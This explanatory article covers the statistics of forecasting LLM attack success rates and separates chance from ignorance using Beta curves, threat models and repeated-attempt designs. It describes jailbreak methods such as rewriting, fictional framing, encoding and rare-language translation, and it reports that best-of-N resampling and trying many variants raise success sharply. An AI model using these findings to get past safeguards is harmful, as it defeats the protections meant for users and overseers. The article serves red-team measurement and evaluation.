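# Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty when forecasting attack success rates

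## What a forecast of attack success can be unsure about

An attack success rate is the share of attacks on an AI system that work. Testers measure it by deliberately attacking the system, which is called red teaming. They send requests the system should refuse, often reworded or disguised, and count how often it complies. Readers of the figure usually want to know what will happen when someone else attacks the system later, so they base a forecast on the measured rate.

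A forecast of attack success can be uncertain for two reasons. An attack may work on one try and fail on the next by chance, even when nothing has changed, which is called aleatoric uncertainty. The forecaster may also not know how often the attack works, which is called epistemic uncertainty. More testing reduces only epistemic uncertainty, so it matters which kind a forecaster is facing.

### From a test to a forecast

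Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the main parts of such a test. The target is the AI system under attack, together with its settings, which include its operator's standing instructions and its "temperature", which controls how randomly it chooses words. A judge decides whether an attack succeeded, and may be a person, a simple search for certain phrases or another AI model. Here, a case is one harmful request or attack prompt, tested against one target, and an attempt is one run of a case. Because most targets choose their words partly at random, the same case can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

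The outcomes in this table are invented. Four cases get five attempts each.

| Case | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | success | success | success | success | 5 of 5 |
| B | failure | success | failure | failure | success | 2 of 5 |
| C | failure | failure | failure | failure | failure | 0 of 5 |
| D | failure | failure | success | failure | failure | 1 of 5 |

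Eight of the 20 attempts succeeded, so the attack success rate (ASR) over attempts is 40%. A tester who had stopped after one attempt per case would have reported 25%, because only case A succeeded on the first attempt. A tester who counts a case as broken if any of its five attempts succeeds would report 75%. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) calls the rate with one attempt per case ASR@1 and the rate with N attempts per case ASR@N, so the 75% is an ASR@5. All three figures are correct, so an ASR means little without the procedure used to measure it.

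All of them are also about the past. If the judge made no mistakes, stating that eight of 20 attempts succeeded requires no probability. Chouldechova and colleagues compare the situation to a medical trial in which 65% of the patients on a new treatment survive for three years. The 65% is a fact about those patients, but the claim that the treatment will do as well for other patients is an inference, which can be wrong even when the count is right.

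People want three different forecasts from a test like this. The first is whether the next attempt at case B will succeed. The second is the success rate over many attempts, say 10,000 runs of case B. Chance matters very little there because lucky and unlucky attempts nearly cancel out, so most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the forecaster's ignorance of the underlying rate. The third is the success rate against a new target, such as next year's model, before anyone has run an attempt on it. The forecaster then has to reason from other targets without knowing how closely the new one resembles them.

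Each of these forecasts depends on the success probability θ (theta), the chance that one attempt at a given case succeeds. Nobody observes θ directly. Two of the five attempts at Case B succeeded, which fits a θ of 40%, but a θ of 20% or 60% could easily have produced the same result.

### Two forecasts of 50%

Two forecasters each give a case a 50% chance of succeeding on the next attempt. The first has watched the attack run several thousand times against the same target, and it worked about half the time, with no pattern to the successes and failures. This is the coin-flip forecast. The second forecaster faces a target that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The developer has just installed a filter, and the forecaster has no idea whether it catches this attack. This is the all-or-nothing forecast, since the attack will work every time or never.

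Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about an outcome that would remain if one knew θ exactly. The coin-flip forecaster knows θ almost exactly but still cannot predict the next attempt. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about θ itself, which suitable evidence could reduce. The all-or-nothing forecaster has this kind of uncertainty and could predict the next attempt perfectly if told θ. A single attempt would be enough to resolve it, because a success would move the all-or-nothing forecast to 100% and a failure would move it to zero. The coin-flip forecast would stay at 50% either way.

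Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the distinction by comparing a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might give even odds on both, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

Epistemic uncertainty therefore belongs to a particular forecaster. The engineer who wrote the filter may know whether it catches the attack, and for that engineer the 50% makes no sense. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, give the example of a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was safe to reach in, though anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed.

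A single percentage cannot express the difference between the two forecasts, and calibration, the usual check on percentages, does not reveal it either. Forecasters are calibrated if the things they call 50% likely happen half the time. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that reads X-rays and gives a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. The scan may be ambiguous, or the model may be unable to tell a clear yes from a clear no. If half of such scans show bones that need a cast, the model is calibrated in either case. A second, independent doctor's opinion on every scan would distinguish the two cases.

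For attacks, the equivalent is to run every case twice. Suppose 100 cases each have a forecast of 50%. If every case is a coin flip, about 25 will succeed twice, about 25 will fail twice and about 50 will do one of each. If every case is all-or-nothing and half of them work, 50 will succeed twice, 50 will fail twice and none will do one of each. With ten attempts, an attacker has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once on a coin-flip case, but the chance on an all-or-nothing case stays at 50%.

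The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty doesn't matter for a bet on a single attempt. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a review of methods for estimating earthquake hazard, illustrates this with a coin flip. The uncertainty is all aleatoric before the flip and all epistemic once the coin has landed but is still covered, yet a rational person should accept the same odds at both moments. The distinction starts to matter when there will be more attempts, or when the forecaster can gather more information before deciding.

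### A curve over the success probability

A forecaster can express the difference by giving a probability distribution over the possible values of θ. Both forecasts have a mean of 0.5, but the coin-flip forecast has nearly all its probability at 0.5, while the all-or-nothing forecast has half at 0 and half at 1.

Kaplan and Garrick reached this idea by asking two questions about a coin: what is the probability of heads on the next toss, and what share of heads will 10,000 tosses produce? The first answer is a number, and the second is a curve that shows how plausible each share is. The average of the curve is the probability for the next toss, but the curve can't be reconstructed from that number. They called this format "probability of frequency" and held that a single number is "not a big enough concept" to communicate risk.

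The Beta distribution is a common choice of curve for something that either succeeds or fails. It is a family of curves over the numbers from 0 to 1, and two parameters set the shape, which can be flat, humped, lopsided or U-shaped. The sketch shows two examples. The higher the curve at a value of θ, the more belief the forecaster puts on that value.

```
       Curve A                      Curve B

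          #                  #                   #
         ###                 #                   #
         ###                 ##                 ##
        #####                ###               ###
       #######               #####################
+---------+---------+        +---------+---------+
0        0.5        1        0        0.5        1
 success probability          success probability
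```

Curve A resembles a coin-flip forecast, with θ almost certainly close to one half. Curve B resembles an all-or-nothing forecast, with θ probably close to zero or one. The mean of θ is 50% in both.

The Beta distribution is popular largely because it is easy to update with new evidence. The forecaster adds the number of observed successes to one of its two parameters and the number of failures to the other. Starting both parameters at 1 gives a flat line, which treats every θ as equally plausible. After the two successes and three failures of case B, the parameters are 3 and 4. The new curve has an average of 43%, and 90% of the belief lies between about 15% and 73%. If case B had succeeded 200 times in 500 attempts, the average would be 40% and 90% of the belief would lie between about 36% and 44%. The forecaster would then know θ much more precisely, but the next attempt would be just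 as hard to predict as before.

A forecaster turns a distribution over θ into a forecast of observable outcomes by working out what each possible θ implies for the outcome and averaging the results, with more weight on the values they find more plausible. This average is the predictive distribution. Suppose a forecaster is 40% confident that an attack works nine times in ten and 60% confident that it works one time in ten. The probability that the next attempt succeeds is then 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42.

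For one attempt, the predictive distribution is a single percentage, which is the same for curves A and B. For ten attempts, it contains a probability for each number of successes from zero to ten, and these probabilities differ between the curves. Counts around five are the most likely under curve A, while counts near zero and near ten are the most likely under curve B. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) worked through a similar example, with a yearly rate of either one in 100 or one in 1,000, in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, a guide to estimating earthquake hazard. They warned that when epistemic uncertainty is very large, a report that gives only the average is incomplete, because high values can pull the average up even when they are very unlikely.

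A Beta curve can also describe real differences in θ between cases, which statisticians call heterogeneity. These are easy to confuse with uncertainty about a single case because the curve looks the same. In the invented table, case A always succeeded and case C never did, so they probably don't share one θ. Chouldechova and colleagues measured such differences on two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, released in 2023. They took 100 harmful prompts and drew 49 responses to each prompt under each of 49 settings. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual prompts changed a good deal. As the temperature rose, many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. A curve drawn through the 100 prompts' success rates would show how the prompts differ, not how unsure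 a forecaster is about any one of them. Whether those differences should count as chance depends on how the forecaster defines the event.

### Where the two terms come from

Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, trace the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to Ian Hacking, who wrote in 1975 about two ideas of probability in use between Pascal's time and Laplace's. Aleatoric probability is a stable frequency, and epistemic probability is a degree of belief.

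Engineers who assessed nuclear plants and earthquakes needed both ideas because they wanted to know how often a rare event happens and had few records to tell them. Kaplan and Garrick called how often the event happens its "frequency" and used "probability" for their uncertainty about that frequency. *Classification of Aleatory Variability and Epistemic Uncertainty for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analyses*, an abstract for a meeting of the Seismological Society of America, reports that earthquake specialists have widely used the distinction since the 1980s but that confusion remains about how to apply it. In their 1997 guide, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission co-sponsored, Budnitz and colleagues chose "aleatory" (the engineers' usual form of "aleatoric") and "epistemic" because the alternatives had too many meanings. Many engineers had been using "uncertainty" for ignorance alone.

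The guide explains the two kinds of uncertainty with a thought experiment. If analysts had several thousand years of earthquake records for a site, their epistemic uncertainty would fall to almost nothing, but they still couldn't say how hard the ground would shake next year. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) offers a more practical rule, under which uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory otherwise. The label therefore depends partly on the modeller's judgement, and people disagree about where the line falls.

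Machine learning took up the terms in the 2010s. Hüllermeier and Waegeman cite Senge and colleagues, who applied the distinction to medical decisions in 2014, and Kendall and Gal, who argued for it in deep learning in 2017. The meaning of "epistemic" became narrower than it had been in risk analysis, where it covered any missing knowledge about how a system behaves, including doubt about whether the analysts had the right kind of model. According to Gruber and colleagues, neural networks are so flexible that researchers came to assume they could represent the right model, and that only its parameters remained to be found. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter comparing the habits of physicists and machine-learning researchers, still describes this narrower sense as the usual one.

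The older, wider sense is safer for attack forecasts. A forecaster who draws a Beta curve for case B has assumed that θ is the same for every attempt. If the developer quietly updates a filter halfway through the test, the curve will be wrong, and its width will not reflect the error. Doubt about whether the statistical model has the right shape is called model-form uncertainty, and it is as epistemic as doubt about θ.

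## Defining the event and deciding which variation counts as chance

A statement such as "this attack works 40% of the time" is too vague to be right or wrong because it doesn't specify the version of the target, the requests, the number of tries or who decides whether an answer is harmful. A forecaster has to specify these first, and the choices also determine how much of the uncertainty is chance and how much is ignorance.

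### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that testers often report an ASR without working out what it estimates. A poll estimates the vote share in a particular electorate. For attacks, the counterpart of the electorate is a threat model, a description of the attackers one is worried about. In the paper, a threat model has three parts: a success criterion s that determines which responses count as harmful, a goal distribution D that describes which harmful requests attackers make and how often, and conditions C that cover limits on the attackers, such as time, information and access to the target.

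With one attempt per request, the ASR estimates

α = Pr[s(R, P) = 1]

where P is a request drawn from D and R is the target's response to the attack under conditions C. An ASR@K estimates a different quantity, the chance that at least one of K responses meets the criterion, and collecting more data won't make the two agree.

Researchers have compared attack success rates (ASRs) that measure different events. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for their attack on one of Meta's Llama 2 models, against 31% for an older method. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the 89% came from picking the best of 392 responses to each request, while the older method got a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the comparison couldn't show which attack was better.

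A complete event definition for a forecast might read as follows. The target is the version of a company's support chatbot that is live on 1 March, with its usual filter and a temperature of 0.7. The attacker can only type into the chat window and gets at most 20 attempts. The request is drawn at random from a list of 300. The attack succeeds if at least one answer contains help that two trained reviewers both consider usable. Changing any of these details can change the success rate substantially.

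The list of requests is easy to overlook. Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% on two OpenAI models for requests about political activities, which they considered to be against OpenAI's rules. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that answering would clearly break the rules for one, was borderline for seven and was plainly allowed for two. A high success rate on such a list is poor evidence that the models are unsafe.

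The success criterion can matter even more. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues ran eight attacks against three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time (*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, October 2026). One attack translated the requests into languages that are rare in training data. Its success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when another model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. The attack ranked first under the first rule and last under the second. Of the 50 answers the researchers read, 31 merely translated the request back into English. Judges also make mistakes in applying a rule, but much of this gap probably comes from the rules themselves.

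The study also varied the attacker's budget. Under the original set-up on a model called Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request had a 64% success rate, compared with 32% for one that wraps it in a fictional story. The researchers then gave the story attack five responses per request instead of one, and cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one. The story attack's success rate rose to 66%, and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. In another experiment, they sent the 50 requests to a Llama 2 model without any disguise. None succeeded on a single attempt, but when they sent each request 100 times, half succeeded at least once under the stricter rule. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the whole study to measure variation between runs, so the exact figures deserve little weight, though the gaps are far too large to ignore.

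### Six layers of variation

Some things still vary even when the event is fully specified. For an attack, these fall into roughly six layers, and any layer can count as chance or as ignorance. This table gives an example of each layer.

| Layer | What varies | Chance if | Ignorance if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | The verdict on the same response | A judge that answers partly at random will score each response afresh | The forecaster doesn't know how strict the judge is |
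| Model response | The answer to the same prompt | The target samples a new answer each time | The target always gives the same answer, which the forecaster hasn't seen |
| Wording | The phrasing of the same request | The attacker picks a phrasing at random for each attempt | The attacker keeps to one untested phrasing |
| Case | The harmful request | The event concerns a random request from a known list | The event concerns one particular request |
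| Attacker | Skill, tools and patience | Many attackers arrive from a familiar population | One unfamiliar group is preparing an attack |
| Target configuration | Version, instructions and filters | The operator sends each user to a random version | One version is live and the forecaster doesn't know which |

Confusing two layers of variation can make a forecast badly wrong. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (May 2026) measured how often an attack still counts as a success if it has to pass the judge several times in a row. They tried four attacks on five open models, using two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's model for spotting harmful text, as judges. Their abstract reports a fall in attack success rate of up to 30 percentage points. In the experiments, requiring ten verdicts instead of one lowered the rate by 12 to 24 points, and one attack's rate fell from 96% to 80%. These sizes are rough because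 the main text describes a set of only ten prompts, though an appendix gives 1,000.

When the researchers set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always gave the same verdict on the same response, the fall disappeared completely. The fall had come from the judge's randomness, so it doesn't show that the attacks are unreliable or that they would often fail for real attackers, whose success doesn't depend on the tester's judge. Someone forecasting the ASR that another lab will report should include this variation, and someone forecasting actual harm should try to remove it.

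### The same variation under two questions

Suppose a target always gives the same answer to the same prompt. A tester has a library of 1,000 attack prompts and knows that 300 of them work, but has lost the record of which ones. The tester should give prompt 17 a 30% chance of working. As in the all-or-nothing forecast, θ is either zero or one, so all of the uncertainty is epistemic.

Now suppose an attacker will pick a prompt from the library at random. The chance of success is again 30%, but finding the lost record wouldn't help, because even a tester who knew the result for every prompt would still say 30% until the attacker had picked one. The target hasn't changed, but the difference between prompts now counts as chance, whereas it counted as ignorance when the question was about prompt 17.

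In practice, the tester wouldn't know that 300 prompts work. Suppose they try 20 random prompts and six succeed. Starting from a flat Beta curve, they should be 90% confident that the share of working prompts is between about 17% and 49%, so the forecast for a random pick involves both kinds of uncertainty. Running each of the 20 prompts 50 times would produce 300 successes in 1,000 attempts. If the tester treated every attempt as separate evidence, the range would shrink to between 28% and 32%. That range would be much too narrow, because they would still have tested only 20 prompts.

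A temperature of zero doesn't guarantee that a target is this predictable. Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts to two Anthropic models at that setting, ten times each. The answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Two differently worded answers may both be refusals, so a forecast should depend on how often the verdict changes.

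A language model samples its words using a random-number generator, whose output is determined by a starting number called the seed. The sampling is therefore not truly random, and someone who knew the seed and controlled everything else could predict the answer. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) discusses the same problem for a die, which is predictable given enough microscopic detail and random only relative to a model that leaves that detail out. This predictability mostly doesn't matter for attack forecasts, because the forecaster can treat the choice of words as chance if neither the attacker nor the forecaster will ever learn the seed.

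### Whether the distinction has a fixed meaning

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" may mean very little if the same variation can be chance under one question and ignorance under another. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025) makes this case with examples in which the standard definitions contradict each other.

In an all-or-nothing forecast, θ is either zero or one. Many researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how much predictions differ across the remaining possible values of θ. Zero and one give opposite predictions, so by this measure the uncertainty is as large as it can be. Others measure it by how many values remain, which makes it close to zero because only two are left out of infinitely many. The first definition is better for deciding whether to run another test, because that decision depends on whether the result could change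 the forecast.

The term "aleatoric" has a similar problem. Suppose a forecaster assumes that success rises in a straight line with prompt length, but the true relation is a curve. Some error will remain no matter how much data the forecaster collects. One school calls this error aleatoric because no straight line can remove it, while another calls it epistemic because a better model could. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, concludes that the label depends on the definitions and the class of models chosen. For attack forecasts, calling the error epistemic is safer, because calling it aleatoric would discourage the forecaster from looking for a better model.

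An ICLR Blogposts essay also describes uncertainty that changes type over time. When a chatbot is unsure what a user wants, the uncertainty is reducible because it can ask another question. Once it decides to stop asking, the uncertainty is irreducible, at least until it has another question to ask. The essay takes this argument from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who left the choice of label to the modeller. By the same reasoning, a forecaster's doubt about a new filter would count as chance once the testing budget ran out.

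Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen themselves give a reason to resist that conclusion, which is that epistemic uncertainty can make separate events depend on one another. Suppose ten cases must all pass the same new filter, which has a 50% chance of stopping all of them and a 50% chance of stopping none. The chance that all ten succeed is 50%. A forecaster who relabelled the doubt as chance when the testing budget ran out, and treated the cases as ten separate coin flips, would wrongly put it at about one in 1,000.

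Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that a common definition of epistemic uncertainty can disagree with a common measure of it by constructing a case where they do. Machine-learning researchers commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, and commonly measure it by how much a hidden fact would reveal about the outcome. In a version of Young's case about attacks, a tester uses only English prompts, which succeed half the time at random. In another language, the attack works always or never, depending on whether the developer trained the filter on that language. Even a million English tests would reveal nothing about whether it works in the other language, but a single attempt in that language would settle it.

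Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts: chance, ignorance that more of the same data would reduce, and ignorance that only a different source of data would reduce. A little variety in the tests may not be enough to reduce the third part. If one test prompt in 1,000 is in the other language, a tester who runs 100 prompts has a 90% chance of never trying that language.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* offers a way out.

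 The paper, published in 2024, agrees that researchers have used the two words for too many different things. It shows, however, that the split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is well defined once the forecaster has stated three things: how much each kind of error costs, how they update on evidence and what evidence they will collect. Then

reducible uncertainty = uncertainty now − expected uncertainty after unlimited further evidence

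and whatever remains is irreducible. If the cost of an error is its square, the natural measure of uncertainty is the variance, which is 0.25 for any single attempt with a 50% forecast. All of it is reducible in the all-or-nothing forecast, and practically none of it in the coin-flip forecast. Nobody collects unlimited evidence, so the paper recommends estimating how far a realistic number of further observations would reduce the uncertainty.

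In engineering, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, treat aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure itself and epistemic uncertainty as a property of the person studying it. "We are looking with imperfect glasses at a random reality," they write. This view suits a building in the wind because engineers can't control the wind, whereas an operator can remove much of a language model's randomness by changing a setting. The view can still work for attacks if the event's definition specifies those settings.

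Whether uncertainty counts as epistemic or aleatoric depends on the event being forecast, what the forecaster already knows and which tests they could run. Two forecasters who agree on all three should also classify the uncertainty the same way.

### Attackers choose

The attacker layer needs separate treatment because attackers look for whatever works rather than picking methods at random. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (May 2026) measured how much this matters in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*. They ran variants of two attacks on small open models, with 100 harmful requests each. In one attack, a second language model rewrites the request over one, two or three rounds. Combining these with three templates for the rewriting model gave nine variants. The other attack puts the request into a code, and they tested 36 variants of it.

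| Attack and target | Average variant | Best variant | At least one variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% |
| Code, Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% |
| Code, Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% |

The last column is the share of requests on which at least one variant succeeded. For the rewriting attack, the variants are the three templates at three rounds.

Each column is a forecast for a different attacker. The average applies to an attacker who picks a variant blindly, the best variant to one who already knows which works best, and the last column to one who is willing to try them all. The average is the easiest figure to distort. If the researchers had added 36 useless variants of the code attack on Mistral-7B, the average would have halved to 8%, while the other two figures would not have changed. Maple and colleagues therefore ask testers to state how they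 weight the variants when they report a mean.

Knowledge can help an attacker even on a single attempt. Suppose there are three wordings, each of which either always works or always fails, and the forecaster gives each an independent 20% chance of working. An attacker who picks one blindly has a 20% chance of success. An attacker who has practised on a copy of the target, and knows which wordings work, succeeds if at least one of them does, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The forecaster knows the same amount about the wordings in both cases, so the forecast must also account for what the attacker knows.

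Usually the forecaster won't know which kind of attacker to expect, but they can make a forecast for each kind and average the results, weighted by how likely each kind is. For the rewriting attack on Mistral-7B, weights of 50% on a blind attacker, 30% on one who knows the best variant and 20% on one who tries everything give a forecast of about 58%. If the question is about one group, the weights express ignorance, and learning more about the group would change them. If it is about a steady stream of attackers in those proportions, the variation between kinds of attacker counts as chance.

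The weights in the attack mix can also change in response to the defence, which doesn't happen with coins or earthquakes. Suppose the developer of Mistral-7B had blocked the best rewriting template. An attacker who relied on it would switch to another, and the second-best template on its own still worked on 55 of the 100 requests. A forecast based on the old mix would miss the switch and make the fix look much more effective than it was.

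## Calculating the two parts from repeated attempts

Once the event is defined, a tester can measure how much of the variation in results is chance and how much comes from real differences between cases. The tester needs more than one attempt per case, but doesn't need to understand how the target works.

### What a second attempt adds

Running every case twice shows whether a 50% success rate comes from cases that each succeed half the time or from a mix of cases that always succeed and cases that never do. As Ahdritz and colleagues point out, one attempt per case can't show this, however many cases the tester runs.

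This table adds a mixed population to those two. In each pair of results, 1 is a success and 0 is a failure, so 10 means the first attempt succeeded and the second failed.

| Population | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case has θ = 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Half have θ = 0, half have θ = 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| A mixed population | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The mixed population lies between the extremes, and a short calculation shows how far. If a case has success probability θ and the two attempts are independent, both succeed with probability θ². Averaged over all cases, the chance of two successes is therefore E[θ²], where E stands for the average, and the chance that a single attempt succeeds is E[θ]. The variance of θ, which measures how much the cases differ, is the average of the squares minus the square of the average:

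Var(θ) = E[θ²] − E[θ]² = P(both succeed) − P(success)²

In the mixed population, P(success) is 0.5 and P(both succeed) is 0.40, so the variance between cases is 0.40 − 0.5² = 0.15. A single yes-or-no outcome with probability p has total variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 here. The remaining 0.10 is variance from chance within cases. The table also shows this value directly, because a success followed by a failure has probability E[θ(1 − θ)], and 10% of the pairs follow that pattern. The within-case variance is always half the share of pairs with different outcomes.

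A small test gives only a rough estimate. With 100 cases from the mixed population, about 20 pairs should disagree, but anything from 12 to 28 would be unsurprising, so the estimate of the within-case part could range from 0.06 to 0.14.

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, used the same subtraction to measure an AI model's epistemic uncertainty. They trained a model on pairs of independent answers to the same question and gave it one answer as input when it predicted the other. If the model's probabilities are already correct, seeing one answer doesn't change its prediction of the other, so the size of the change measures its epistemic uncertainty. The same is true of a person forecasting attacks. In the mixed population, the forecast for a new case starts at 50%, but after one success it should rise to 0.40/0.50, or 80%. Multiplying the 30-point rise by the 50%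 chance of seeing that success gives 0.15 again.

The method fails if the second attempt isn't fresh. *Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia et al., 2025) extends the pairs method to numerical outcomes and proves that using one outcome twice gives the total variance instead of the epistemic part. A tester could easily make this mistake by reusing the random seed or reading a cached response. Every pair would then agree, so attacks that each have a 50% chance of success would look as if each one always succeeds or always fails.

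The event being forecast determines what a tester must resample for the second attempt. If the event allows the attacker a new wording on every attempt, the second attempt needs a new wording. If the event concerns one fixed wording, the second attempt should reuse it, because a new wording would add variation that the event excludes. The tester can also measure the judge's randomness separately by having it score the same response twice.

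### More than two attempts

The invented results for cases A to D, with five attempts each, show how the calculation works with more attempts. The four success rates were 100%, 40%, 0% and 20%, and their variance is 0.187 (dividing by three, as is usual for a sample of four). This overestimates the real variance between cases, because chance also adds to the spread of the observed rates. To correct for this, the tester first estimates the variance of a single attempt within each case as rate × (1 − rate) × 5/4, which averages 0.125 over the four cases. A rate based on five attempts has a fifth of that variance, or 0.025. Subtracting 0.025 from 0.187 leaves an estimated variance of 0.162 between cases.

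*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) corrects for luck in the same way when it compares configurations of AI agents over repeated runs. It then reports the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the total variance that comes from real differences:

ICC = between-case variance / (between-case variance + within-case variance)

The ICC is 60% for the mixed population and 56% for cases A to D, though four cases are far too few for a reliable figure. The paper warns that pooling several tasks can inflate the ICC, because the calculation counts differences between the tasks' averages as differences between configurations. The same problem affects attack tests. If a test set combines requests about malware with requests for rude jokes, the between-case part may mostly reflect the difference in average success rate between those two topics.

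The ICC also shows how far to trust a ranking of cases. With n attempts per case, the share of the variation in observed rates that reflects real differences is

n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC)

For an ICC of 60%, this share is 75% with two attempts, 88% with five and 98% with 32. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) found that estimates of the ICC stabilized after eight to 16 trials per question on structured tasks, but needed at least 32 on complex reasoning. Those trials measured how accurately agents answered questions, so the numbers may not carry over to attacks.

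*The Instability of Safety* (December 2025) contains attack-like data of this kind, from 876 harmful prompts each sent to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model Meta released in 2024, under 20 combinations of seed and temperature. The model refused 83.1% of the time, partly complied 10.9% of the time and fully complied 5.9% of the time. For 68% of the prompts, the decision was the same under all 20 combinations. If every prompt had had the same chance of each decision, only about 2.5% would have been that consistent (0.831 to the 20th power), so the chances must differ greatly between prompts.

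The decision changed at least once for the other 32% of prompts, so there was variation within prompts too. Some of that variation comes from changes in temperature, which wouldn't count as chance for a target with fixed settings. The share also depends on the judge, and fell to 27.3% when a different model did the judging.

### Chance, differences and ignorance of the population

Outcomes vary by chance within a case, and cases differ from one another. The tester is also uncertain about the population the cases come from. In the mixed population, the average θ is 0.5 and the variance between cases is 0.15, but a real tester would have to estimate both from a limited sample. A wide Beta curve could mean that the cases differ a lot, or that the tester has seen too few of them to know the average.

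The forecast determines which of these spreads matter.

| Forecast | Chance within a case | Differences between cases | Ignorance of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next attempt at one new case | matters | matters | matters |
| Success rate over many attempts at one new case | averages out | matters | matters |
| Success rate over many new cases | averages out | averages out | matters |

These differences affect how a tester should divide attempts among cases. Suppose the tester can make 1,000 attempts on the mixed population and wants to estimate its average success rate. Twenty cases with 50 attempts each give a standard error (the typical size of the error) of about 9 percentage points. Five hundred cases with two attempts each reduce it to 2 points. A thousand cases with one attempt each reduce it only to 1.6 points, and then the tester can't separate chance from heterogeneity. Two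 attempts per case are therefore a good default when the main goal is to estimate the population average.

Heterogeneity becomes epistemic uncertainty when the forecaster is asked about one particular case, as with prompt 17, and can't tell where it falls in the population. Johnson et al. and Ahdritz et al. both say that a predictor's epistemic uncertainty arises because it groups together cases with different true probabilities.

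Better information about the case therefore reduces the epistemic part. Suppose half of the mixed population consists of requests hidden in code, with an average θ of 0.8, and the other half of plain requests, with an average of 0.2. The difference between the two types accounts for 0.09 of the 0.15 variance between cases. Someone who knows that the new case is a request hidden in code should forecast 80%, with a total variance of 0.16. Chance still contributes 0.10, and the other 0.06 is uncertainty about how this case differs from others of its type. Labeling the existing attempts by type is enough to reduce the epistemic part from 0.15 to 0.06, without any new attempts.

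Gruber and colleagues define aleatoric uncertainty relative to the inputs a model uses. If the only input is that a case came from the mixed population, their definition makes the whole 0.25 aleatoric. This definition is consistent, but it hides how much a single attempt at the case would change the forecast, which would move from 50% to 80% if the attempt succeeded or 20% if it failed. For a question about one case, it's better to count 0.15 of the 0.25 as epistemic.

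### Updating a belief about one case

The pairs method describes a population. A forecaster who cares about one case can instead run that case repeatedly and update a Beta curve. Adding successes to one parameter and failures to the other works because of the shape of the curve. A Beta curve with parameters a and b has a height proportional to

θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1)

If the success probability is θ, a particular sequence with s successes and f failures has probability θ^s × (1 − θ)^f. Bayes' rule for updating beliefs multiplies the old curve by this probability, which adds the exponents:

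θ^(a+s−1) × (1 − θ)^(b+f−1)

The result is another Beta curve, with parameters a + s and b + f. Its average, μ, is (a + s)/(a + b + n), where n is the number of attempts. In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the variance of the updated curve as μ(1 − μ)/(n + 3) for a starting curve with a + b = 2, such as the flat one. They used these formulas in a predictor they entered in a competition.

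The variance of the next outcome splits in the same way as for a population, except that the averages are now over the forecaster's belief about one θ. Let Y be 1 if the next attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. Its variance is E[θ] − E[θ]², and adding and subtracting E[θ²] gives

Var(Y) = (E[θ] − E[θ²]) + (E[θ²] − E[θ]²) = E[θ(1 − θ)] + Var(θ)

The law of total variance splits the variance of an attempt's outcome into two parts. E[θ(1 − θ)] is the aleatoric part, the variance that would remain on average if we knew θ. Var(θ) is the epistemic part.

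Two forecasters both start from a flat curve. One sees two successes in four attempts and the other sees 200 in 400. Both give the next attempt a 50% chance of success, so the total variance is 0.25 for each. The epistemic part is 0.25/7 = 0.0357 after four attempts and 0.25/403 = 0.0006 after 400. One more success would raise the forecast to 57% in the small test but only to 50.1% in the large one.

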